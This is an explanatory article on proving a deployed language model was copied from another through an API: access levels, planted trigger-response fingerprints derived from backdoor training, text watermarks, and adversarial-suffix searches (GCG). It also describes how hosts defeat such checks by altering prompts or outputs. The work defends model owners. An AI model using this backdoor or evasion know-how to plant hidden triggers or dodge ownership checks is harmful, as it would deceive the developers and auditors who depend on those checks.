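# Verifying where a deployed AI model came from: what an owner can check through an API and what extra access adds

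## What is an owner trying to prove, and what can the owner see?

Model provenance verification means finding out whether somebody built one AI model from another. It mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that continue a text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Training an LLM from scratch takes a lot of computing power, data and engineering work, but copying the finished weights takes almost none, so developers want a way to recognise their own model inside somebody else's product.

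In a typical dispute, a company might publish the weights of a chat model under a licence that forbids commercial use, or an employee might leave with weights that the company never meant to publish. Some months later, a rival starts selling a chat service whose answers resemble those of the company's model. The rival says it trained the model itself. The company can only open an account and type questions. Here the company is the *owner*, the rival is the *host*, and the model behind the rival's service is the *suspect model*.

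*SoK*, a survey of the field (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes two real disputes of this kind. In one, a comparison of models revealed that a Stanford student group had plagiarised a model called MiniCPM. In the other, several studies suggested that a well-known open-source model may descend from Qwen-2.5. Because that suspect model was open, anyone could compare its weights with Qwen's. An owner can't do this when the suspect model is available only through a chat service.

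Theft is only one reason to check where a model came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) also describes a customer who pays a vendor to adapt a particular model and receives only an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Knowing a model's ancestry also helps with security, because hostile prompts tuned on a pretrained model work better on its descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models, so a user can identify which weaknesses to look for.

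### When two models count as the same

A host has little reason to serve the owner's file unchanged. It may fine-tune the model, which continues the training on new examples and shifts the weights a little. It may also quantize the model, rounding the weights to a coarser scale so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models by combining their weights, often by averaging. Each of these steps changes the weights and many of the answers, so the owner needs to define what counts as "the same model".

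Shao and colleagues call a suspect model derived if it inherits "a substantial portion of its learned parameters" from the owner's model, along with its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, give post-training (fine-tuning and related methods) and quantization as examples of derivation. Ogawa and colleagues count only fine-tuning, because a merged model has several parents and does not fit into a family tree. All three accounts involve inherited weights, so a *derived model* is one whose weights came from the owner's model, whatever the host did to them afterwards. This definition has no sharp boundary, because no experiment can determine how much inheritance is "substantial". If a merge takes 70 per cent of every weight from the owner's model and 30 per cent from another, few people would dispute that it is derived, but they might if the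 owner's share were 5 per cent.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, complicates testing. The new model can end up sounding very much like the existing one without receiving any of that model's weights, so it is not a derived model under the inheritance definition. But an owner who can only send queries sees only behaviour, which is what distillation copies. A test that flags a distilled model is wrong if the owner is trying to prove that weights were copied, but may be correct if the claim is that behaviour was copied. The owner has to decide which claim to prove before running the test.

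Shared ancestry causes similar confusion. If the owner fine-tuned an open-weight model that hundreds of others also fine-tuned, all the resulting models are related even though nobody stole anything. The owner then needs to show that the suspect model inherited what the owner's own training added. As Ogawa and colleagues point out, a similarity score also cannot show which of two models came first, because it stays the same when the models swap places.

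The owner looks for a *fingerprint*, behaviour that a model shares with models derived from it but not with independent models. An owner can train a fingerprint into the model before release (a planted fingerprint) or search for one that the model has without such training (a natural fingerprint). Papers use the term differently. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) uses "fingerprint" for a planted signal and "watermark" for marks that tie a piece of generated text to a model. Shao and colleagues class planted signals as watermarking and, like *AdaptPrint* (2026) and *FLIPS* (2026), reserve "fingerprint" for traits that a model has without planting.

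### The claim as a statistical test

Two unrelated models will agree on many questions because they were trained on much of the same internet data. An owner therefore has to show more agreement than chance and common training data would produce. In statistical terms, this is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's, and the owner looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if that were true.

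Take an owner with ten questions to which its model gives odd answers. The owner first puts the questions to a number of unrelated models and finds that such a model gives the same odd answer about one time in ten. Then the owner queries the suspect service, and five of the ten answers match. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis:

$$\Pr(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.0016.$$

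An independent model would do this about once in 600 tries. That rate is not the probability that this particular host is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was beforehand.

The owner sets a cutoff in advance and flags any model whose number of matches reaches it. With a cutoff of four, the test wrongly flags 1.3 per cent of independent models, which is its *false positive rate*. If derived models still give each odd answer six times in ten after the host fine-tunes them, the test catches 94.5 per cent of them, which is its *true positive rate*. Raising the cutoff to five lowers the false positive rate to 0.16 per cent and the true positive rate to 83 per cent.

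All of these figures depend on the "one time in ten" rate and assume that the ten questions are independent. If they are ten variants of one question, matches tend to occur together, and the true p-value is much larger than the formula suggests. The owner also has to estimate the one-in-ten rate. Hu and colleagues set their threshold by running the test on models they know to be unrelated to the owner's. This is sensible, but the resulting error rate is only as good as the sample of unrelated models.

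Published rates can be shares of models or shares of texts. Hu and colleagues count whole models, 463 post-trained and 230 quantized. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) trains 100 chosen texts into a model and reports the share of them that the test recognises, at a threshold where it wrongly recognises at most 5 per cent of texts the model was not trained on. Its 97 per cent for one model is therefore the share of the 100 texts recognised, not the share of stolen models the test would catch.

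Related research reverses the null hypothesis. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a service has silently changed its model, so its null hypothesis is that two services are identical, and a small p-value is evidence of a difference. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. That sensitivity makes it unsuitable for an owner trying to prove theft, because a stolen model would fail a test of identity after even brief fine-tuning.

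### From a query to an answer

The host runs every step between an owner's question and the reply, and what the owner can learn depends on those steps. A chat service first wraps the user's message in a *chat template*, a fixed frame of text and role markers. In a common design, the frame opens with a marker for the system's turn, followed by the *system prompt*, the host's standing instructions ("you are a helpful assistant for a furniture shop"). The user's message comes next, between markers that open and close the user's turn, and then a marker opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Developers train chat models on one template, and a host that fine-tunes the model can train it on another.

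The service then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Role markers usually have their own tokens, and a careful service treats a marker typed by a user as ordinary text. The owner writes only the middle of the sequence that the model receives, and the text around it can make a check fail. Russinovich and Salem tested fingerprints that an owner reads from the first words of a reply, and a system instruction to begin every answer with "ANSWER:" defeated a simple version of the check.

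For every token in its vocabulary the model now computes a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random from them. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With logits $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. The software draws a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until it draws a token that ends the turn. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, by convention at temperature 1. In this example, the log-probabilities are −0.41,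 −1.41 and −2.41.

The model's computation also introduces randomness, which is easier to overlook. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the reported log-probabilities varied around their averages. The arithmetic changes slightly because requests share a processor with other people's requests and successive ones run on different machines. So an owner who sets the temperature to zero, or fixes the seed of the random draw where the API allows it, may still get two different replies to the same question.

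The host can filter or rewrite the model's output before returning it. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), which addresses the related problem of checking that a provider runs a model unmodified, notes that the host can inspect incoming queries, decide how to process them and choose which answers to return. A host could even return the same answer to every query, which would leave the owner with nothing to test.

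### Two kinds of access

An owner's access depends on how much of the model's input the owner sets and how much of its output the owner can read. The usual levels of access, from weakest to strongest, combine the two.

| Access | What the owner sets | What the owner reads |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | nothing | text that other users obtained |
| Black-box | the user's message | the reply as text |
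| Input-format control | the exact token sequence | the reply as text |
| Top-k log-probabilities | the user's message | the reply, plus log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens at each position |
| Scoring of supplied text | the exact prompt and the exact continuation | the log-probability of every token in the continuation |
| White-box | everything | everything, weights included |

The order is for convenience. Input-format control concerns the model's input and top-k log-probabilities its output, so an owner may have one, both or neither.

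An owner who can only observe a model's outputs has the least to work with, because they cannot choose a question that derived and independent models would answer differently. Black-box access lets the owner choose such questions. It also lets them roughly estimate the model's probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, a fallback that *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions for models whose APIs hide the probabilities. Counting works for likely tokens. With a thousand repetitions, the owner can estimate a probability of 0.3 to within about three percentage points, but will most likely never see a token with a probability of one in 100,000.

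Top-k access has a milder form of the same limitation. A token outside the k likeliest has no reported value, and the owner knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one on the list. How much this matters depends on whether the tokens the owner needs are in the top k. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) studied a model's yes-or-no verdicts and recomputed its scores as if an API had returned only the top 20 tokens. The area under the ROC curve, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.0001 because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the top tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) presents a planted fingerprint that an owner reads from lower-ranked tokens. Its detector works with the top 40, more than commercial APIs commonly return.

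Scoring removes the blind spot. The owner supplies a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$, and the software runs the model over $y$ as though the model had written it, a procedure called teacher forcing. The result is the log-probability of each token of $y$ given everything before it, and the sum,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

measures how likely the model was to produce exactly that text. The owner can ask about a sentence the model would never write of its own accord. No sampling takes place, so temperature and seed drop out.

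### Why "gray-box" needs a qualifier

Researchers use "gray-box" for most kinds of access between text answers and weights, but they define it differently. Hu and colleagues, whose method is called LLMPrint, use it for an API that reveals token probabilities, either for each token or for the top k. Xu and colleagues mean access to generated text together with logits or loss values, where loss is the averaged negative log-probability of a text. Ogawa and colleagues mean scoring access, which lets a verifier submit any prompt and any continuation and get back a number for every token. Scoring access provides much more than top-k access and also requires control of the input.

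Russinovich and Salem instead use "gray-box" to describe extra control over the input. Their gray-box owner can set the format of the prompt but still receives only text. They introduced this setting for base models whose fingerprints had become much weaker under black-box access after someone fine-tuned them with a new template. The owner does not know which template the fine-tuning used.

Outside the fingerprinting literature, "grey-box" has a broader meaning. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) apply it to any limited view of a system's inner workings, including the activations of single neurons, and say that such access comes in many degrees. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses numbered levels instead of the term. The lowest is reply text, the next is log-probabilities, and the six above that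 are hidden states, the model's intermediate results at different depths.

Papers also use "black-box" inconsistently. *Echoes within the Reasoning* describes its setting as black-box although it needs log-probabilities, while *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) classes access to logits as gray-box. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024), by Yang and Wu, reconstructs the full set of logits from the partial ones an API returns and calls that black-box. FLIPS excludes the same work from the strict black-box setting, and Xu and colleagues list it among methods that typically assume white-box access. This confusion affects what researchers believe has already been done. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no earlier provenance method had used gray-box access, but by their definition Yang and Wu had done so a year before and called it black-box.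 The term "gray-box" is informative only if a paper also specifies whether the extra access is control of the input format or output probabilities, and, if probabilities, for which tokens.

### What current APIs offer

*Echoes within the Reasoning* includes a survey from the first half of 2026 that covers documentation for commercial APIs and for the serving software used by hosts of open-weight models. The limits apply to each position in the reply.

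| Provider or software | Log-probabilities on offer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (Responses API) | up to 20 |
| Google Gemini | up to 20 |
| DeepSeek | up to 20; some reasoning endpoints may restrict them |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | up to 5 |
| Cloudflare, hosting Kimi and GLM models | up to 20 |
| vLLM | for generated tokens and for the prompt |
| SGLang | for the likeliest tokens and for tokens the caller names |
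| Text Generation Inference | for the n likeliest tokens |
| TensorRT-LLM | for each generated token, if the operator configures it |

The commercial services in the table report scores for tokens that the model generated. Scoring supplied text is largely limited to open-source engines. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed scores for supplied text in its main analysis. It could not get these scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so it used a yes-or-no question and the log-probabilities of the first token instead. The other closed services it tried either rejected the request or answered without usable log-probabilities.

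The survey lists only providers that return log-probabilities, so it makes the feature look more common than it is. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach in 2025 returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* argues that switching log-probabilities off would harm a dishonest host's business, because customers' software expects them. That harm cannot be very great, since roughly three in four endpoints don't return them.

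Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tend to give an owner less information. OpenAI's Responses API lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but the *Create chat completion* page warns that support for parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Users on OpenAI's developer forum have reported some details for the GPT-5 series. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes an error message refusing log-probabilities for reasoning models. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models return them when reasoning effort is set to "none", but not when the user also requests answers in a fixed data format. According to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature when its reasoning is off. OpenAI's top model is now GPT-6 Astra, according to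 *Using GPT-6*, and results from the older series may not apply to it. Hidden reasoning also gives the owner less control over the input, because the visible answer follows on from text that the owner neither wrote nor read.

A raw completion endpoint comes closest to giving an owner full control over the model's input through an API. It takes a string and continues it without adding role markers. vLLM can serve one alongside its chat endpoint, but the host decides whether outsiders can reach it. If the API lets the caller prefill the first words of the assistant's turn, the owner controls the end of the token sequence, while the host still controls the system prompt at the beginning. In both cases, the owner relies on the host's software to pass the string along unchanged.

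## How does an owner check for a planted response using text alone?

Before releasing a model, an owner can prepare for a dispute by planting responses that can later be checked using text alone. The owner writes a set of secret prompts, called keys, and chooses for each one a response that other models are unlikely to give. The owner then briefly fine-tunes the model on these pairs, releases the altered weights and keeps the pairs private. If a suspicious service appears later, the owner sends it the keys as ordinary chat messages, counts the matching replies and compares the count with a cutoff set beforehand.

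The idea of planting a response comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. A backdoor meant to prove ownership has to survive the host's fine-tuning without making the model worse, and it should almost never appear in an unrelated model. These requirements conflict. For example, a bizarre response seldom occurs by chance, but teaching a model to give bizarre responses can damage it.

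### Ten keys with one response

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) gave the first full method for fingerprinting models that generate text. Each key is a string of random characters, drawn from classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon and arbitrary tokens in the model's vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten keys have the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training on these ten examples alone could make the model respond to ordinary prompts with nonsense, so the method adds five regularising samples per key, which are ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. The full training set has sixty examples, and one graphics processor can fingerprint a model with 13 billion weights in under a minute.

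The paper tests several variants of the recipe, and the most durable one cannot be checked through an API. It changes only the embedding layer (the table that turns each token into numbers) and trains a small extra module, the adapter, which the owner keeps secret. After fine-tuning on other data, all ten keys still worked on each of the eleven models in the experiment. But to check for them, the owner has to take the embedding layer out of the suspect model and combine it with the adapter and the rest of the original weights, which requires white-box access. Another variant changes the embedding layer alone and can be checked through text, but the models memorised the pairs poorly and lost the most ability. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, is therefore the practical choice for an owner who expects to have only API access.

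Full fine-tuning at first left only 32 to 44 per cent of the keys working after further training on ten of the eleven models, and benchmark scores had dropped. The researchers had trained each model to predict the whole example, including its random characters, so much of the training went into learning noise. They then trained the models to predict only the response, and put the key in a short dialogue in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt a message and hints that it is a fingerprint. With these changes, all the keys survived in eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and 75 per cent survived in the twelfth. Average scores on 24 benchmark tasks rose slightly, possibly because the regularising samples had taught the models to follow instructions.

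Later papers found the fingerprint much less durable. Xu and colleagues put it into four models and fine-tuned each on three datasets. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues adapted the fingerprint to three chat models, fine-tuned each in six ways, and ran the ownership test five times in each of the 18 cases. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one fingerprinted model on four datasets.

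| Measured by | Model | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B | 0% of keys worked |
| Xu and colleagues | Falcon-7B | 25–50% of keys worked |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 75–100% of keys worked |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | three chat models, 1 to 8 billion weights | test succeeded every time in 1 of 18 cases |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | test succeeded in 3 of 4 cases |

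The rows use different measures: Xu and colleagues counted surviving keys, while the other two groups counted successful tests and accepted a single match among eight keys as success. That lenient rule makes the 1 in 18 look worse. The results for LLaMA2-7B are the hardest to reconcile, because the original paper reported that every key survived on the same model. Xu and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but the original paper had found full survival under LoRA too. *KinGuard* (2026) also found the fully fine-tuned variant unreliable. An owner would be unwise to rely on a figure published for another model, and can learn more by fine-tuning a fingerprinted copy of their own model on several datasets before release.

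### How many matches are enough?

The cutoff depends on how often an independent model would match by accident. Suppose that each of ten keys has a 1 per cent chance of drawing the planted response from an unrelated model, and that the owner requires three matches. If the ten outcomes are independent, the false positive rate is

$$\Pr(X \ge 3) = \sum_{k=3}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.00011,$$

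or about one independent model in 8,800. Requiring two matches would give 0.43 per cent, and accepting a single match would give 9.6 per cent.

The owner has to justify the 1 per cent figure by experiment. If the owner sends the ten keys to 30 unrelated models and none of the 300 replies matches, the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, again assuming independence. Some published "false positive rates" instead measure how likely customers are to trigger the planted response by accident. *DNF* (2026), for example, reports a rate of 0.03 per cent because 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts set off its fingerprint. The calculation above needs the rate at which unrelated models match the keys, which *DNF* separately reports as zero.

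The weaker assumption is that matches on different keys are independent. In Instructional Fingerprinting the keys look alike and share one response, so a model can learn a general rule (answer "hedgehog" to garbled text with a request to decrypt it) instead of ten separate facts. The paper's tests suggest that this happened. After fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, the fingerprinted LLaMA2-13B gave the planted response to 35.7 per cent of inputs that only resembled the keys, and to none of the ordinary inputs. If an unrelated model had learned the same rule, perhaps because published key–response pairs were in its training data, it would match on most of the keys at once.

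Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1 per cent of independent models match all ten keys and the other 99 per cent match none. Each key still has a 1 per cent chance of a match, but the three-match rule now wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent models, nearly ninety times the rate that the formula gives.

The same problem affects the true positive rate. If each key independently has a 40 per cent chance of surviving fine-tuning, the three-match rule catches 83 per cent of derived models. If fine-tuning instead erases all the keys in 60 per cent of models and none in the rest, the rule catches only 40 per cent. The zeros for both LLaMA models in the table suggest that keys tend to disappear together.

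An owner can reduce the dependence by writing keys on unrelated subjects and giving them different responses. Russinovich and Salem's Chain & Hash scheme (*Hey, That's My Model!*) uses a cryptographic hash to pick each response from a list of 256, which also makes false claims of ownership harder. But its pairs have not lasted well in other researchers' tests. None survived fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments the test succeeded after two of four fine-tunings.

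### Plausible responses in large numbers

A host can easily notice keys made of random characters, and an owner with only ten keys will soon run out if the host blocks each one after seeing it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore use natural questions as keys and choose responses that are sensible but uncommon. A model asked for the official language of Germany would normally answer "German", so the owner might plant "Deutsch".

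Their method, Perinucleus sampling, uses the model itself to find such responses. The software computes the probability of every possible next token after the question and sorts the tokens from most to least likely. It goes down the list until the probabilities add up to 0.8, then picks one of the next three tokens at random. On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of 0.014. Because the token is already a plausible continuation, training has to change the weights less than it would for a random response. To limit the damage further, the software moves the weights three quarters of the way back towards the original after each training step and mixes text generated by the original model into the training data.

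Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs of keys and plausible responses in Llama-3.1-8B this way, about a hundred times more than earlier schemes could, with little loss on a standard set of benchmarks. Random responses lowered the scores more. With so many keys, an owner can use each one once and discard it. An owner who licenses the model to several companies can also plant different keys in each copy to find out which copy leaked.

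The random choice among three tokens gives a guarantee about false positives that holds for any independent model. Whatever probabilities that model gives to the three candidates, they add up to at most 1, so a secret random choice among them has, on average, at most a one-in-three chance of being the model's answer. With $M$ keys, $k$ candidates for each and a cutoff of $m$ matches (where $m$ exceeds $M/k$), Nasery and colleagues show that the false positive rate is at most

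$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

This bound is safe but expensive. For 1,024 keys, three candidates and a false positive rate of 0.001, the owner needs 401 matches.

A model fails the test if fewer than 401 planted pairs survive, so a failure doesn't show that all the pairs are gone. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their fingerprinted model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and found that more of their pairs survived than with earlier designs. Gloaguen and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs and applied the cutoff of 401. The test succeeded after only 1 of 18 fine-tunings. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, it failed after all four. If an unrelated model matched each key independently 1.4 per cent of the time, a cutoff of 28 matches would be enough for the same false positive rate. A derived model that retained 300 pairs would then be easy to recognise,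 yet it fails the test as Gloaguen and colleagues ran it. An owner could lower the cutoff by measuring the match rate on unrelated models, but the guarantee would then cover only models like those in the sample.

Other designs keep the pairs but change how the owner writes them into the weights. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) edits selected weights directly, using keys that mix languages. On a model with 9 billion weights, the fingerprint retained 88.1 per cent of its strength after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 94.2 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics. According to the paper, the mathematics data weakened it less because narrow training data disturbs fewer of the weights that hold the fingerprint. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the weight changes from a text description. Nearly all of its models with 3 and 7 billion weights kept their fingerprints through three rounds of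 fine-tuning, but the experiment included only models whose fingerprints had worked perfectly beforehand. For *DNF*, between 62 and 91 per cent of keys survived. All these figures come from the designers' own experiments, as does the 100 per cent for Instructional Fingerprinting.

Every design based on pairs also depends on the host passing the key and the reply through mostly unchanged. A host's system prompt can disrupt a planted response, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* shows that a host can defeat even plausible planted responses by altering the model's output.

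### A signal spread over many answers

In Gloaguen and colleagues' method, the owner chooses a subject or a language, such as French, and trains the model to leave a faint statistical mark on everything it writes about that subject or in that language, so the check doesn't require an exact match. The mark is a red-green watermark, which other researchers had developed to label machine-written text. At each position, a secret number and the preceding token determine a pseudorandom split of the vocabulary into 25 per cent green and 75 per cent red tokens. The watermark adds 4 to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its odds relative to any red token by about 55.

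Watermarking software usually makes this adjustment while the model generates text, but a host who has the weights could leave the software out. The owner therefore trains the model to reproduce the adjusted probabilities without the software, using a frozen copy of the original model to supply the targets. On French text, the model learns to match the copy's probabilities with the watermark added. On other text, it learns to stay close to the copy's unadjusted probabilities.

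To run the check, the owner sends 1,000 ordinary French questions, joins the replies together and counts the green tokens. Text from an unrelated model should contain about 25 per cent, and the owner measures the excess as a number of standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{\hat\gamma - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}},$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the green share among $n$ tokens after the owner removes repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens. (The full test adds a small correction; leaving it out makes the test stricter.) With 10,000 tokens, an unrelated model should produce about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of 43. A false positive rate of 0.001 corresponds to a cutoff of 3.09 standard deviations, or 2,634 green tokens. A green share of 26.4 per cent is therefore enough, and because the required excess shrinks as the text gets longer, an owner can make up for a weak signal with more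 questions. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate the cost of 1,000 questions at about $0.20.

With French as the subject, this test succeeded in every run after all 18 fine-tunings, and also after quantization and after pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero. Fine-tuning on French conversations weakened the signal in each reply, but the test still detected it. The watermark faded less during fine-tuning when it was restricted to one subject than when it marked all of the model's output.

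The 100 per cent result does not hold for every subject. Sun and colleagues used LoRA to plant the watermark in answers to mathematics questions, and the test failed after three of four fine-tunings. Gloaguen and colleagues had already found that mathematics gives a weaker signal, because the watermark works only where the model can choose between words, and calculations leave little choice. The two groups also inserted the watermark differently, so the subject may not fully explain the difference in results.

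The watermark harms French-speaking users most. Average benchmark scores barely changed, and accuracy on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points. But when another AI model graded the answers out of ten, Llama-3.1-8B's grade in French fell from 6.9 to 4.8, while its mathematics grade stayed at 8.5. The smallest model's French grade fell from 5.1 to 3.2. A weaker watermark does less harm but takes more questions to detect. An owner with many French-speaking customers would probably choose a different subject for the watermark.

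Sun and colleagues propose PROSE, a method that puts the signal into sentence structure. The owner writes a private set of templates for the closing sentence of an answer in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for how the parts of a sentence relate in meaning, regardless of exact wording. A second model writes answers that end in these patterns, a parser discards those that don't match, and the owner fine-tunes the model on an equal mixture of the remaining answers and ordinary instructions. To check a model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the chosen subject. An AI judge decides whether each closing sentence fits a template, and the owner claims the model if more than 22 do. Based on tests of unmarked models, Sun and colleagues estimate that an unrelated model would average no more than about three matches.

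PROSE passed all 57 tests on three fingerprinted models under various prompts, settings and modifications, and it survived all four fine-tunings of Qwen2.5-3B. The evidence on false positives is thinner, because Sun and colleagues report model-level results for only three unmarked models. Their figures on how much ability a model loses are also hard to interpret. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with seven fingerprinted versions, covering PROSE and five other designs, and all seven had higher average scores than the unmarked model. Planting a fingerprint is unlikely to improve a model in general, but the extra training may have helped with these tasks. With only about 100 questions per benchmark, a difference of several points can also arise by chance.

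PROSE also passes to models that never received the owner's weights. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 answers from a fingerprinted one, only 50 of them about mathematics, and 57 of the new model's 100 test answers fitted the templates. None of the other five designs carried over. An owner therefore cannot conclude from a PROSE match alone that the host copied the weights.

None of these methods can help with a model that the owner released without a fingerprint, or with a copy that an employee took if it was saved before the owner planted one. Adding a fingerprint to the next version protects only that version and models derived from it, and a host can keep using the old file. In either case, the owner has to look for behaviour that the model acquired in its ordinary training.

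## How can text alone identify a model that was never marked?

Ordinary training leaves a model with habits nobody chose, such as particular wrong answers, and some of these survive fine-tuning. Researchers use these habits as natural fingerprints in two ways. In a *targeted* test, the owner searches for prompts that draw particular answers from their own model, records each prompt with its answer, and later counts how many of those answers the suspect model gives. In an *untargeted* test, the owner sends the same prompts to both models and measures how similar the replies are, without specifying any reply in advance.

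A targeted test works much like a check for planted keys, except that the owner finds the prompt-response pairs instead of training them into the model. This means the owner can prepare the test even after the host has copied the model. The search requires full access to the owner's model, but the suspect model only has to return text.

### Early methods and the LeaFBench benchmark

TRAP, a method from 2024, adds a string of meaningless tokens to a prompt so that the owner's model replies with a number chosen beforehand, such as 6532. An algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) finds the string. It starts with arbitrary tokens and shortlists replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how changes in the input would affect the probability of the target reply. It then tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this for hundreds of steps.

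TRAP's designers wanted to recognise one exact model, so they had no reason to look for strings that also work on its descendants. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested TRAP on 32 suspect models with Llama as the owner's model. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was only 0.67, which means a randomly chosen derived model had a 67% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen independent one, compared with 50% for guessing.

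LLMmap, an untargeted method from 2025, sends eight hand-written queries. A neural network converts the replies into a list of numbers, which the owner compares with the lists for known models.

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, LeaFBench, for their survey to test how well such methods work after the changes that hosts ordinarily make. It contains 149 model instances based on seven foundation models and covers 13 kinds of modification. Some of these change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging. Others change only how the host runs the model, through system prompts, sampling settings or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The survey compared eight methods on 1,937 test cases, which pair each of 13 possible source models with each of the 149 instances.

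| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derived models flagged at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | internal activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | statistics of gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | replies to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | distributions of replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
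| LLMmap | replies to eight queries | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The first four methods need white-box access, and the last four use only text. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the best text-only method missed almost two thirds of the derived models, while PDF missed fewer than one in a hundred. TRAP had the highest AUC of the text-only methods but flagged the fewest models at that rate. A high AUC can come from good ranking in the middle of the range, which is little use to an owner who must avoid false accusations.

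On average, distillation and fine-tuning hurt the text-only methods most. On fully fine-tuned models, TRAP's AUC fell to 0.62 and the other three text-only methods scored between 0.50 and 0.54. MET, which tests whether two services run the identical model, unsurprisingly scored 0.505. TRAP's AUC was higher under quantization (0.74) and under changes to system prompts and sampling settings (0.73 to 0.76), although retrieval lowered it to 0.70.

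On distilled models, TRAP's AUC fell further, to 0.57. HuRef and PDF, which examine only weights, ranked every one of these models correctly, so the developers had evidently started from the source model's weights and then trained on another model's answers.

Results were also worse when the owner's model was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for base models and from 0.78 to 0.89 for chat models. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more varied replies, which makes any fingerprint in them weaker.

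### Comparing how answers change

Two unrelated models often give similar answers because the question largely determines what a good answer contains. ZeroPrint, an untargeted method, instead compares how each model's answer changes when the question changes slightly. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, some of whom also wrote the survey, justify this with a model of a single artificial neuron. It has an input $X$, a weight $W$, a constant $K$ and a non-linear function $f$:

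$$Y = f(WX+K), \qquad D = \frac{dY}{dX} = W f'(WX+K).$$

The output $Y$ depends on the weight $W$ only through $f$, which can map different values to similar outputs. In the derivative $D$, the weight also appears as a direct multiplier. The paper compares the two by their Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer could estimate $W$ from each. For normally distributed inputs and under a first-order approximation, $D$ carries at least four times as much information as $Y$. The proof covers one neuron with one weight, so it motivates the method but doesn't show that the same ratio holds for an LLM.

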